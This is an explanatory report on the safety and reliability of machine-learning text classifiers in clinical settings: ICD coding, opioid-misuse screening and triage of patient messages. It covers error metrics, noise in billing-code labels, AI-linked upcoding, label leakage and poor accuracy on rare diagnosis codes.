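# Safety and reliability of machine-learning text classifiers in clinical decision support

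## What clinical text classifiers do and how their errors reach patients

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of text one or more labels from a fixed list. In medicine, the text may be a doctor's note, a patient's message, a phone call transcript or a discharge summary, which is written at the end of a hospital stay. The label may be a diagnosis code, a warning that the patient could have a certain condition, or a level of urgency. Hospitals use some of these labels for billing and statistics. Others are used in clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians or patients information to help them make decisions about care. Much of what doctors and nurses record exists only as free text, which other software cannot easily count or search until it has been labelled. Classification is the most studied task in clinical language processing, with a share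 of almost 30% in *From admission to discharge*, a survey by Klug, Beckh and colleagues (2024).

A classifier with a given error rate can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on who or what acts on its labels and how soon anyone would notice a wrong one.

### Three jobs

ICD coding translates a patient's documents into entries from the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diagnoses. Trained coders do this by hand, and in Taiwan a certified coder needs 22 minutes on average for one inpatient record, according to Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*. They adapted a medical language model called BioMistral to the task and put it, along with two other models, into the daily work of ten coders at a medical centre in Kaohsiung for 13 weeks. The system suggests a set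 of codes for a discharge summary, and a coder makes the final decision. There are many possible codes to choose from, as the researchers counted 11,991 different ones in 125,820 summaries from that hospital.

A classifier can also search notes for patients whom staff might overlook. The University of Wisconsin's hospital previously had no formal screening for opioid misuse, so whether a patient saw an addiction specialist depended on the treating doctor. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes the hospital's automated screening system, which collects all notes from the first 24 hours of a stay and computes a probability of opioid misuse. If the probability is high enough, a clinician who opens the patient's chart sees an alert recommending a consultation with the addiction service.

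Patients now send their doctors many written messages, and someone has to work out which ones are urgent. The Southern California Permanente Medical Group has used a classifier called the Smart Messaging Tool since March 2023 to label messages by topic and move the most serious to the top of the inbox. Permanente Medicine's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* gives the example of a patient who writes that they feel weak and cannot move an arm, and who may not know how quickly they need to get to an emergency room.

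### From text to label

*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) describes a coding classifier whose steps are typical. Software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In MIMIC-3, a collection of intensive-care records that is a standard test in this field, the average note has 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens. The kind of language model that Huang and colleagues used typically accepts only 512 tokens at a time. If the rest of the note is dropped, a diagnosis that appears only there can never produce a code. When the researchers cut the input of an older classifier to 512 words, its micro-F1 (a score that pools the decisions on all codes) fell from 57.5% to 47.3%. PLM-ICD instead processes the whole note in consecutive segments and joins the results. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that represents it in its context.

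The next step is label attention. For each code, the model gives every token a weight. The weights for one code add up to 1, and the model uses them to form a weighted average of the token vectors. For a diabetes code most of the weight might fall on "insulin", for a fracture code on "fell" and "left hip". Each code thus gets its own summary of the note, a vector D. The model combines D with another vector, L, which it has learned for that code, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

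p = σ(L · D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A threshold then turns the number into a label. If p reaches the threshold, the note receives the code.

Huang and colleagues set the values in L and the rest of the model by training it on 47,724 discharge summaries and the codes recorded for each. Training adjusts the values to reduce a penalty. For a recorded code with score p, the penalty is −log p; for any other code, it is −log(1 − p). The penalty for a recorded code is about 0.7 if its score is 0.5 and about 4.6 if its score is 0.01, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. A mistake here is any disagreement with the record, even if the record is wrong.

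Attention weights are also used as explanations. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) describes how coding systems present the tokens with the largest weights as the reason for a code. Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* that it is still disputed whether the weights show how the model arrived at its result.

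ICD coding is a multi-label task: a note may deserve one code or twenty, and the model scores each code separately. In single-label classification every text gets exactly one label, such as urgent or not urgent. The Wisconsin screener belongs to the single-label kind. It also has an extra step, in which another program replaces phrases in the notes with identifiers from a medical dictionary, so that "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" enter the model as different concepts. Its threshold is 0.05. That sounds low, but in validation nearly all patients without opioid misuse scored lower still, and 76% of those above the line were true cases. (Whether a score of 0.05 really means a 5% chance is a question of calibration.)

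A large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind chatbots, can classify text without training on labelled examples of the task. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, tested GPT-4o on messages from outpatients in central Illinois. In one set-up, they gave it only a written instruction to answer yes if a message was medically urgent and no otherwise. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that computes a probability from the words in a message. Prompting is appealing because it avoids the time needed to label training examples. Kaiser Permanente's Northern California region trained its message classifier on more than 20,000 messages that nurses had annotated, according to *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*.

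A classifier that returns only a yes or no has no threshold to adjust. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 set-ups on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The LLMs returned only a flag, so the researchers could not trade missed cases against false alarms by moving a threshold, as they could with the trained classifiers. A hospital using such an LLM has to rewrite the prompt and test again to change that balance. This limit came from how the LLMs were configured, and an LLM that returned a usable score would not have it.

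### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 patient messages, of which 50 are urgent. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not urgent | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix, and the usual measures all come from it. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are urgent (40 of 135, or 30%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.43. It is low if either one is low, and it does not count the 855 messages that the classifier correctly left unflagged. A coding system has one such table for every code, and micro-F1 and macro-F1 are two ways of averaging over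 them.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is misleading when true cases are rare. In the Medicaid study, physicians judged 165 of the 2,000 messages hazardous. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught three of them, although it was instructed to err toward escalation. It raised ten false alarms, so its accuracy was 91.4%, slightly below the 91.75% that a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

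Precision also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 invented messages were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of 7%. The Wisconsin screener also looks for an uncommon condition, opioid misuse. In validation elsewhere, it had a specificity of 99% and produced 26 alerts per 1,000 patients, about six of them false. A silent test on 100 stays at Wisconsin gave a specificity of 92%, which Afshar and colleagues describe as similar to the published results. But they expected about 3% of inpatients to misuse opioids, and at that rate a specificity of 92% means about 78 false alerts per 1,000 patients. Even 96%, the top of the confidence interval, means about 39. The sample was too small to settle which figure is right, but the difference is large for the staff who answer the alerts.

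### How a wrong label reaches a patient

If the classifier misses a message from a patient who cannot move an arm, the patient waits longer for a response. The message stays in the ordinary queue, where a medical assistant or care coordinator will usually be the first to read it. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that clinicians in Southern California took 22 hours to respond to high-acuity messages before the Smart Messaging Tool was introduced and 5 hours afterwards. A missed message may lose much of that gain. The classifier does not account for all of the 17-hour reduction, since the medical group also set up a hub of clinicians to answer messages. In Northern California, the label also influences who reads a message. Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* reports that regional staff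 resolved 1.5 million of nearly 5 million messages over five months of 2023 before they reached a doctor's inbox.

On this route, a missed urgent message can seriously harm a patient within hours, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time. The Southern California developers therefore configured their models to tolerate more false positives for high-acuity labels, and accepted lower scores on conventional metrics. But if a model flags nearly every message as urgent, the queue is hardly ranked. One logistic regression in the Medicaid study caught 160 of the 165 hazardous messages, but it flagged 1,825 of the 2,000 messages to do so.

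A wrong diagnosis in the record takes longer to affect the patient. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London patient who was invited to a diabetes screening although he did not have diabetes. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, and she and the patient traced it to a summary by an AI tool called Annie, which had also added suspected heart disease and a made-up hospital address. Annie writes summaries and is not a classifier, but a classifier's false label could affect a patient in the same way if it entered the record and a later process treated it as fact.

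The patient in that case lost some time. Another patient might get a drug for a disease they do not have, or miss a drug because the record seems to rule it out, and a nurse might not ask. Patients in the focus groups of *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS* described wrong information that followed them through their care, and some were uneasy about being the last check on it. *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* cites a US study of 22,000 patients who read their own notes. One in five reported an error, and 40% of those thought it was serious. These figures are based on patients' own judgements and cover errors from any source.

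When a classifier misjudges a message, the error happens once, but a false diagnosis added to a patient's record stays there until someone removes it. If a classifier adds a false diagnosis in 1% of hospital stays and nobody removes any, almost 10% of patients will have at least one in their record after ten stays, assuming the errors are independent. Every clinician who later reads the record can see these entries.

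Codes also go to other software, and a person may never read them. Many insurers pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group, a category that depends on the patient's codes. Dai and colleagues found that their classifier coded better when its input included the patient's medical history. But a history lists old conditions along with current ones, and the coding rules allow a code only for conditions that affected the present stay. A classifier that relies on the history may therefore cause hospitals to bill for illnesses that nobody treated. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because random overpayments and underpayments partly cancel out across thousands of claims, while errors in one direction add up. A prediction model that takes those codes as input will then be biased in the same direction. Choudhury and Asan (2020) point out in *Role of Artificial Intelligence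 in Patient Safety Outcomes* that a fault in a widely used system can injure many patients, whereas one clinician's error reaches only a few.

How many of these errors reach the record depends on who checks the suggested codes. On summaries from the Kaohsiung trial, the best version of BioMistral had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 75% across all codes, so about one suggestion in five was wrong and a quarter of the correct codes were missing. That performance would be poor for sorting emergencies, but AI assistance still saved the coders time because an expert reviewed the suggestions before they entered the record. *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management* also says that candidate codes must be kept separate from final coding decisions. Commercial practice is moving in the opposite direction, and *Large Language Models in Surgery* describes products that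 generate codes directly from clinical notes and carry them through to the insurance claim with less manual review.

### Direct and administrative uses

The opioid alert and the ranked inbox inform care directly, since a clinician sees the label and acts on it for that patient. Coding is administrative, and Klug and colleagues treat billing as a part of the hospital journey that does not directly influence care. This division describes reasonably well who uses the label first, but it is a weaker guide to risk, because diagnoses entered for one purpose tend to be used for others.

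Coding and clinical care meet mainly in the problem list, the running list of a patient's conditions in the electronic record. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* calls an accurate list a foundation for clinical care and population health management, and includes disease prediction among its uses. Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, report that decision support and AI tools increasingly rely on these lists, although doubts about the lists' accuracy persist. If a hospital adds billing codes to the list, or to the models that use it, a code accepted to settle a claim can later raise or lower a patient's risk score. Health services also use these codes for planning, and researchers use them to study diseases. Developers train new classifiers on them too, as Huang and colleagues did with PLM-ICD, so a new model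 can learn old coding errors.

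## Errors in the labels that classifiers learn from

Coding classifiers such as PLM-ICD learn from billing codes mainly because the codes already exist. Hospitals code inpatient stays to get paid, so their discharge summaries already have labels. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) estimated that having two professional coders recode all 52,726 admissions in MIMIC-III would take about 115 weeks and cost $316,000. This assumes 5 minutes and $3 per document for each coder, not counting a third coder to settle disagreements. To their knowledge, nobody had done it. Developers therefore use the hospital's original codes as reference labels, treating them as correct both when they train a classifier and when they score it.

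Label noise is the mismatch between reference labels and the truth. Billing codes introduce several kinds of label noise, which cause different problems.

### Conditions that nobody coded

Most discharge summaries in MIMIC-3 (92%) contain a short list of the patient's diagnoses. Searle and colleagues ran MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text and links them to dictionary entries, on these lists and compared the results with the codes the hospital had assigned. For each of the ten most frequent codes, between 0 and 35% of occurrences appeared to be missing, meaning that a doctor had written the diagnosis down but no coder had recorded it. Hypertension, the most frequent code, had 3,312 potentially missing cases (16%).

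MedCAT makes mistakes too. Two reviewers checked 1,580 of the apparent omissions and marked 88% as correct, and the researchers dropped the codes that failed the check. Some sepsis codes may also appear to be missing because the coder chose a more specific code. But the researchers ran MedCAT only on the diagnosis list, so the count leaves out conditions mentioned only elsewhere in the summary. The records date from 2001 to 2012 and come from one Boston hospital, so the percentages are weak evidence about coding today. They matter because researchers still train and compare classifiers on this dataset.

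The length of a patient's diagnosis list correlated with the number of apparent omissions (0.50), but only weakly with the number of assigned codes (0.17). This is partly because a longer list offers more chances to miss something. Searle and colleagues point out that coders also work to strict schedules and must finish a minimum number of cases each day. Whatever the cause, patients with the most diagnoses are likely to have the least complete labels.

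Humphries and colleagues found a larger gap in a study of 2,256 patients at a UK emergency department, summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital coding misses half of addiction cases* (2026). Human reviewers found that 12.1% of visits involved alcohol, drugs or self-harm. The hospital's codes showed 6.0%, so they missed at least half of the cases. Clinicians flagged 10.0%. An LLM running inside the hospital flagged 15.6%, which is above the reviewers' figure, so at least a fifth of its flags must have been wrong. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was still higher than the clinicians', at 0.94 to 0.98 across the three categories compared with 0.79 to 0.93. The codes also under-recorded combinations of problems, with an average of 1.07 of the three categories per affected patient, compared with the reviewers' 1.32.

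Missing codes are a bigger problem when the coded patients differ from the uncoded ones, as they did in a Finnish study described in *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death* (Talby, 2026). Talby's company builds software that computes risk scores from the full record, so he has an interest in this finding. The study used a language model to search 10.6 million record entries for 102,525 patients aged 50 to 80. It found 31,987 new cases of falls, compared with 4,090 in the diagnosis codes. Patients whose incontinence was identified from notes died at twice the rate of other patients, while those identified from codes died at 0.65 times the rate. A classifier trained on those codes would learn to recognise an unusually healthy group.

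Talby also cites a study of 1,596 American veterans with prostate cancer. Their problem lists contained only 8% of the heart attacks and 46% of the diabetes cases that researchers found by reading the notes. Specificity was above 94%, so the errors were mostly omissions. In records like these, a missing diagnosis is weak evidence that the patient does not have the condition, but standard training treats every missing code as a definite negative label.

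### Codes that the note does not support

Labels can also include conditions that do not appear in the note. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn that this happens in MIMIC-4, the successor to MIMIC-3. The coder may have made a mistake, or may have found the condition in another document. Searle and colleagues looked at 4,000 cases in which the hospital had assigned a code that MedCAT had not found in the diagnosis list. Only 21.6% of these codes had wording in the list that MedCAT had overlooked. The rest came from elsewhere in the record or were wrong.

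If the coder used a document other than the discharge summary, the code is right for the patient, but a classifier that reads only the summary lacks the evidence for it. Training still penalises the classifier for giving the code a low score. It can reduce that penalty by predicting the condition from things that often accompany it, such as the patient's age or other diseases. In use, it may then assign the code to patients who have those features but not the condition.

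Coding rules also forbid coders to infer a diagnosis, so a laboratory result that plainly indicates kidney disease is not coded unless a clinician has written down the diagnosis. The labels can therefore be correct under the rules but miss diseases that the patient has. This is acceptable for a billing assistant, but developers need different labels to build a classifier that finds patients with kidney disease.

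Coders also disagree with one another, and few published figures show how much. Searle and colleagues knew of only two systematic evaluations, both from the UK. One reported coding accuracy of 50 to 98%, and the other reported error rates of 1 to 45.8%. The first range is hard to interpret because the hospitals used different methods. Some had qualified coders check the work and others had lay people do it, and not all of them drew random samples.

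Their own check gives a measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A qualified coder and a doctoral student judged whether MedCAT's suggestions were correct. Their kappa was 0.85 for codes that the hospital had also assigned and 0.80 for codes it had apparently omitted. If each reviewer accepted about 88% of the apparent omissions, they would agree on 79% by chance, and a kappa of 0.80 would mean that they actually agreed on about 96%. This agreement is high, but the reviewers only had to accept or reject one suggestion at a time. Two coders who each start from an uncoded chart and choose among thousands of codes can disagree in many more ways.

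### What noisy labels do to a score

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 discharge summaries are from patients with hypertension. Coders record the condition in 140 of the 200, omit it from 60 and never add it falsely. Classifier A finds 95% of both the coded and the uncoded cases (133 and 57) and wrongly flags 10 other patients. Classifier B, which has learned the coders' pattern of omissions, finds the same 133 coded cases but only 6 of the uncoded ones, and also wrongly flags 10 patients.

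| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 149 |
| Precision, scored against the codes | 67% | 89% |
| Recall, scored against the codes | 95% | 95% |
| F1, scored against the codes | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Precision, scored against the truth | 95% | 93% |
| Recall, scored against the truth | 95% | 70% |
| F1, scored against the truth | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A developer who has only the codes would pick B, which misses 61 patients, over A, which misses 10, because the 57 uncoded cases that A finds count as false alarms. Missing codes lower even a perfect classifier's measured F1. If coders record a share s of the true cases and add no false ones, its measured recall is 100%, precision is s, and F1 is 2s / (1 + s). F1 is then 0.82 when coders record 70% of cases and 0.67 when they record half, which is roughly the rate in the UK emergency department.

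A classifier can learn such habits through ordinary training. If coders recorded the condition in a share q of the notes that the model cannot tell apart, the average logarithmic penalty is lowest when the score p equals q. For example, if coders omit 30% of hypertension cases at random, the score for a clear case settles near 0.7. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still flags that case, so random omissions, up to a point, harm the evaluation more than the classifier.

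Omissions that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If coders record hypertension in 80% of simple cases but only 40% of complicated ones, the model can learn to lower its score to 0.4 when a record shows signs of a complicated case, such as a long list of other diseases. It then misses hypertension in the patients whose records were already incomplete, and scores better in evaluation for doing so. The correlation Searle and colleagues found in MIMIC-3 suggests that real omissions follow this kind of pattern.

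Omitted codes complicate comparisons between classifiers trained on a hospital's codes and LLMs that work from the official coding rules. In tests by Yock and colleagues on common codes in MIMIC-4, PLM-ICD reached a micro-F1 of 0.656 and the best LLM-based system reached 0.607. PLM-ICD had trained on the same hospital's records, so part of its lead may be real skill and part may be familiarity with what that hospital's coders tend to leave out. A score against the hospital's codes cannot separate the two.

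Developers can avoid the problem by having experts judge the texts directly, as physicians did for the 2,000 Medicaid messages. Repairing the existing labels is cheaper. Searle and colleagues released a version of the MIMIC-3 codes that marks each one as confirmed by their method, newly found or unconfirmed.

### Codes chosen for payment

Hospitals lose money when a coder omits a diagnosis that would have raised the payment, so they have much more reason to search for missing codes than for extra ones. AI tools have made it cheap to search for missing codes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, estimates that more complex coding added $942 million to its member companies' costs in 2024 and 2025.

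Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that the association reached this figure by comparing claims for inpatient stays in 2024 and 2025 with those in 2023. Secondary diagnoses, the conditions listed in addition to the main reason for a stay, accounted for $653 million because they can move a claim into a higher-paying category. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, but blood transfusions did not. The association argues that if patients had really been sicker, they would have received more treatment.

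Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which found that more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools as complex coding grew. The association thinks these tools are well suited to secondary diagnoses because a single laboratory value may be enough to suggest one. However, the overlap in timing does not establish that the tools caused the increase. The association's earlier analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, also linked the shift to AI because it matched vendors' announcements and hospitals' survey answers. Luke Chalker, who leads the association's data science, acknowledges that several factors contribute.

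The American Hospital Association replied that the $942 million analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), it says that hospitals have legal and contractual duties to code correctly, and that their patients really are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics. These trends could explain a gradual rise in complexity across all patients, but they are less convincing as an explanation for a 55% rise in one diagnosis, within one type of surgery, in under three years.

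Claims data cannot settle the dispute, because a claim lists diagnoses, procedures and charges but does not contain the doctor's notes or laboratory results. If claims show that a diagnosis became more frequent but the expected treatment did not, that is reasonable evidence that patients had not simply become sicker, but it does not establish whether they had the added conditions. Doctors reserve transfusions for more serious cases of anaemia, for example, so a patient can have a mild form and never receive one. Coders also omit many documented conditions, so a tool that reads the whole chart would raise the number of diagnoses even if it made no mistakes.

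In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the insurers' vice president of clinical affairs, said there may be "an element of correct coding", but she thinks upcoding (billing for more severe illness than is justified) is more likely. The health economist Christopher Whaley said that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, while some have no influence on the patient's care. The latter are a problem for the hospitals, because a condition that had no bearing on the stay should not be coded even if the patient has it. Accurate coding would also raise costs, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). The $942 million is therefore an estimate of extra spending, and nobody can convert it into a number of false diagnoses without reviewing the patients' charts.

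*The Feed* (2026), a newsletter on health technology, describes a Blue Cross Blue Shield audit of diagnosis codes for anaemia after blood loss. At the hospitals that adopted AI coding fastest, the share of patients with this code rose from about 4% to over 12% in under three years. Reviewers reportedly read charts from the hospital with the steepest rise and found that fewer than one in five coded cases met the definition of the condition. If that is right, most of those codes were false, but a hospital with such an extreme rise is a poor guide to the others.

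The incentive adds unwarranted codes, whereas the older errors were omissions. A classifier trained on recent codes from such a hospital would learn to diagnose anaemia too readily, while one trained on its older codes might miss it.

### Label leakage

Even an accurate code can ruin a model if a developer uses it as input too early. Coders finalise the codes for a hospital stay after the patient has left or died, so a developer who uses them to "predict" something that happened during the stay gives the model information about the answer, a problem called label leakage.

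Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how large the effect can be. They trained three common types of model to predict which patients died, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-4, of which 2.0% ended in death. The only input was the list of ICD codes from the same admission. The best model, a logistic regression, reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the other two reached 0.971 and 0.973. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All three models beat published models that had used the same dataset but far more information about each patient.

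The codes with the most weight explain the result. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. In another model, the most important code was a do-not-resuscitate order. A superficial injury to the cornea also ranked high, at 17th. The researchers suggest that clinicians document such a minor problem mainly when the patient is stable, which would make the code a sign of survival.

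Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. On the first day, the record contains only the abdominal pain, so a model that learned to look for cardiac arrest has little to use. The code for cardiac arrest is added too late to inform any decision about the patient's care. The model's high AUROC therefore measures how well it recognises deaths that have already happened.

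A review of 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC data found that, of the 92 that predicted an event within the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as input, although the dataset's documentation warns against it. The reviewers suspect this mistake is at least as common with private hospital datasets, which outsiders cannot inspect, but they had no data to test this. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* also uses each admission's codes to predict in-hospital death, though it aims to study how data change over time, not to supply a bedside tool.

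Removing the most obvious codes does not fully solve the problem. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* recommends excluding do-not-resuscitate and palliative-care codes and keeping only diagnoses flagged as present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues object that coders add this flag after assigning the codes. The flag can correctly mark a patient's appendicitis as present on admission even though the admitting doctor did not yet know about it.

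They recommend instead that developers choose the moment of prediction in advance and use only data stored in the record system by then. Codes from earlier stays can qualify if nobody revised them later in a payment dispute. The same rule applies to text. A discharge summary describes how the stay ended, so a classifier that uses one to predict an event during that stay has the same flaw as the mortality models. The Wisconsin opioid screener uses only notes from the first 24 hours, which exist by the time its alert appears.

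## Error rates on rare diagnosis codes

Even with perfect labels, a coding classifier would have too few examples of most diagnoses. *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-4 contains 26,096 different codes, over 70% of which occur fewer than 10 times. A few codes for chronic conditions such as diabetes dominate the data while most codes are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail.

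Many patients have at least one rare diagnosis code. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, counted 18,143 codes with fewer than 10 occurrences in 122,278 discharge summaries. These codes make up only about 2.5% of all code assignments, but 30,332 summaries (25%) contain at least one. A classifier that never predicts them would produce an incomplete list of codes for a quarter of hospital stays, even if it made no other mistakes.

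A rare code can stand for a common disease. The US version of ICD-10 has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes, and many of them are fine subdivisions. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) note in *Code Like Humans* that sepsis appears 39 times in the classification, with separate codes for sepsis caused by anthrax and sepsis after a procedure. If a classifier picks the wrong sepsis code, the record still shows that the patient had sepsis, whereas the diagnosis is missing if it picks none. F1 nevertheless penalises the wrong code more heavily than the missing one, because the wrong code counts as both a false positive and a false negative.

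Some of the missed codes matter a great deal. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) describes a patient in MIMIC-3 who had drunk bleach in a suicide attempt. GKI-ICD, the strongest earlier classifier in the paper's comparison, did not predict the rare code for the poisoning, although the note mentions "actual drinking of bleach".

### Why rare codes get low scores

Huang and colleagues built PLM-ICD on a language model pretrained on a large amount of biomedical text, which may well have included the word "anthrax". But label attention also relies on values that the model learns separately for each code, and it can learn what evidence for a code looks like only from notes with that code.

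The training set that Chen and colleagues used has 110,441 notes. If a code occurs in five of them, the other 110,436 train the model to lower that code's score. The correction from each note is proportional to the difference between the label (1 if the code is recorded, 0 if not) and the score p. If every score started at 0.5, the total upward and downward corrections would be in the ratio 2.5 to 55,218. For a model that cannot yet tell the notes apart, the corrections cancel when p = 5/110,441, or about 1 in 22,000.

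A note needs very strong evidence to lift such a score above the threshold. Yock and colleagues used a threshold of 0.45 for PLM-ICD, which corresponds to odds of 0.82. Raising the odds from 1 in 22,000 to 0.82 takes wording that is about 18,000 times as likely in notes with the code as in notes without it, compared with about 7 times for a code that occurs in 10% of notes. An explicit diagnosis can be specific enough for the rare code, but the model has only five notes from which to learn which of some 2,000 tokens mattered.

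Classifiers do even worse on codes with no training cases, because nothing in training raises those codes' scores. Motzfeldt and colleagues point out that developers usually leave such codes out of the model, so it cannot assign most of the 70,000 diagnoses, including some serious conditions.

Developers usually set a single threshold for all codes, which adds to the problem. Cheng and colleagues tried every value from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest micro-F1 on a set of validation notes. Because rare codes make up so few of the assignments, this procedure finds the threshold that suits common codes. Setting a separate threshold for each code would require validation cases for each one. The validation set in Chen and colleagues' split has 4,017 notes and contains 6,738 of the codes, so about three-quarters of the codes have no case to tune on.

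### Two ways of averaging F1

For a single code, let TP be the number of cases the classifier finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases it misses. Then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) describes micro-F1 as treating every pairing of a note and a code as a separate prediction. Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all codes and computes F1 once from the totals. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each code and averages the results.

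In an invented example, a hospital uses 100 codes. Ten are common, with 1,000 cases each, and the classifier has a precision and recall of 0.8 on each. The other 90 have five cases each, and the classifier never predicts them.

| | 10 common codes | 90 rare codes | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10,000 | 450 | 10,450 |
| Found (TP) | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Missed (FN) | 2,000 | 450 | 2,450 |
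| False alarms (FP) | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Micro-F1 is 16,000 / (16,000 + 2,000 + 2,450), or 0.78. Macro-F1 is (10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0) / 100, or 0.08. Making the classifier perfect on all 90 rare codes would raise micro-F1 only to 0.81. Raising precision and recall on the ten common codes from 0.80 to 0.83 would have about the same effect and is usually much easier. A developer trying to raise micro-F1 therefore has little reason to spend time on rare codes.

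Macro-F1 is the better guide to rare codes, but published values are hard to compare, partly because studies differ in how they treat codes with no cases in the test set. The test notes in Chen and colleagues' split contain only 9,159 of the 26,096 codes. If all the others count as zero, even a perfect classifier gets a macro-F1 of 35%. In a 2023 replication study of older coding models, Joakim Edin and colleagues corrected this by averaging only over codes that occur in the test set, which roughly doubled the scores. Their benchmark also leaves out every code with fewer than 10 occurrences. Liu and Nguyen list a macro-F1 of 21.1% for PLM-ICD on that benchmark and 4.9% in another group's test on the full set of MIMIC-4 codes. The first figure doesn't measure performance on 70% of those codes.

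A second formula averages precision and recall over the codes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The result can be misleadingly high. If one code has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, the average of their F1 scores is 0.18, but the second formula gives 0.55.

AUROC is even less informative here. In the test where PLM-ICD had a macro-F1 of 4.9%, its AUROC averaged over codes was 91.9%. Suppose only one of the 7,851 test notes has a certain code, and it scores higher than 92% of the others. Any threshold low enough to flag that note would also raise more than 600 false alarms, because that many notes without the code score higher.

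### Accuracy by number of training cases

According to Motzfeldt and colleagues, F1 in the 2023 replication study rose with the logarithm of the number of training cases up to about 100, then levelled off. They call codes below that point rare, and Yock and colleagues also set the threshold at 100.

Newer results suggest that 100 training cases are not enough. Cheng and colleagues grouped the MIMIC-4 codes by number of training cases and computed micro-F1 within each group. PLM-CA is similar to PLM-ICD but uses a different attention step. GKI-ICD also uses medical knowledge about each code, as does CoLa-ICD, Cheng and colleagues' own classifier.

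| Training cases per code | Number of codes | PLM-CA | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19,532 | 0.023 | 0.127 | 0.204 |
| 11–50 | 3,906 | 0.153 | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| 51–100 | 960 | 0.273 | 0.398 | 0.426 |
| 101–500 | 1,067 | 0.425 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| More than 500 | 480 | 0.598 | 0.632 | 0.659 |

PLM-CA hardly ever gets the rarest codes right. If it raised no false alarms, its F1 of 0.023 would mean it found one case in 86. CoLa-ICD is much better, but if its precision and recall were equal, it would still miss about four in five cases, and about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

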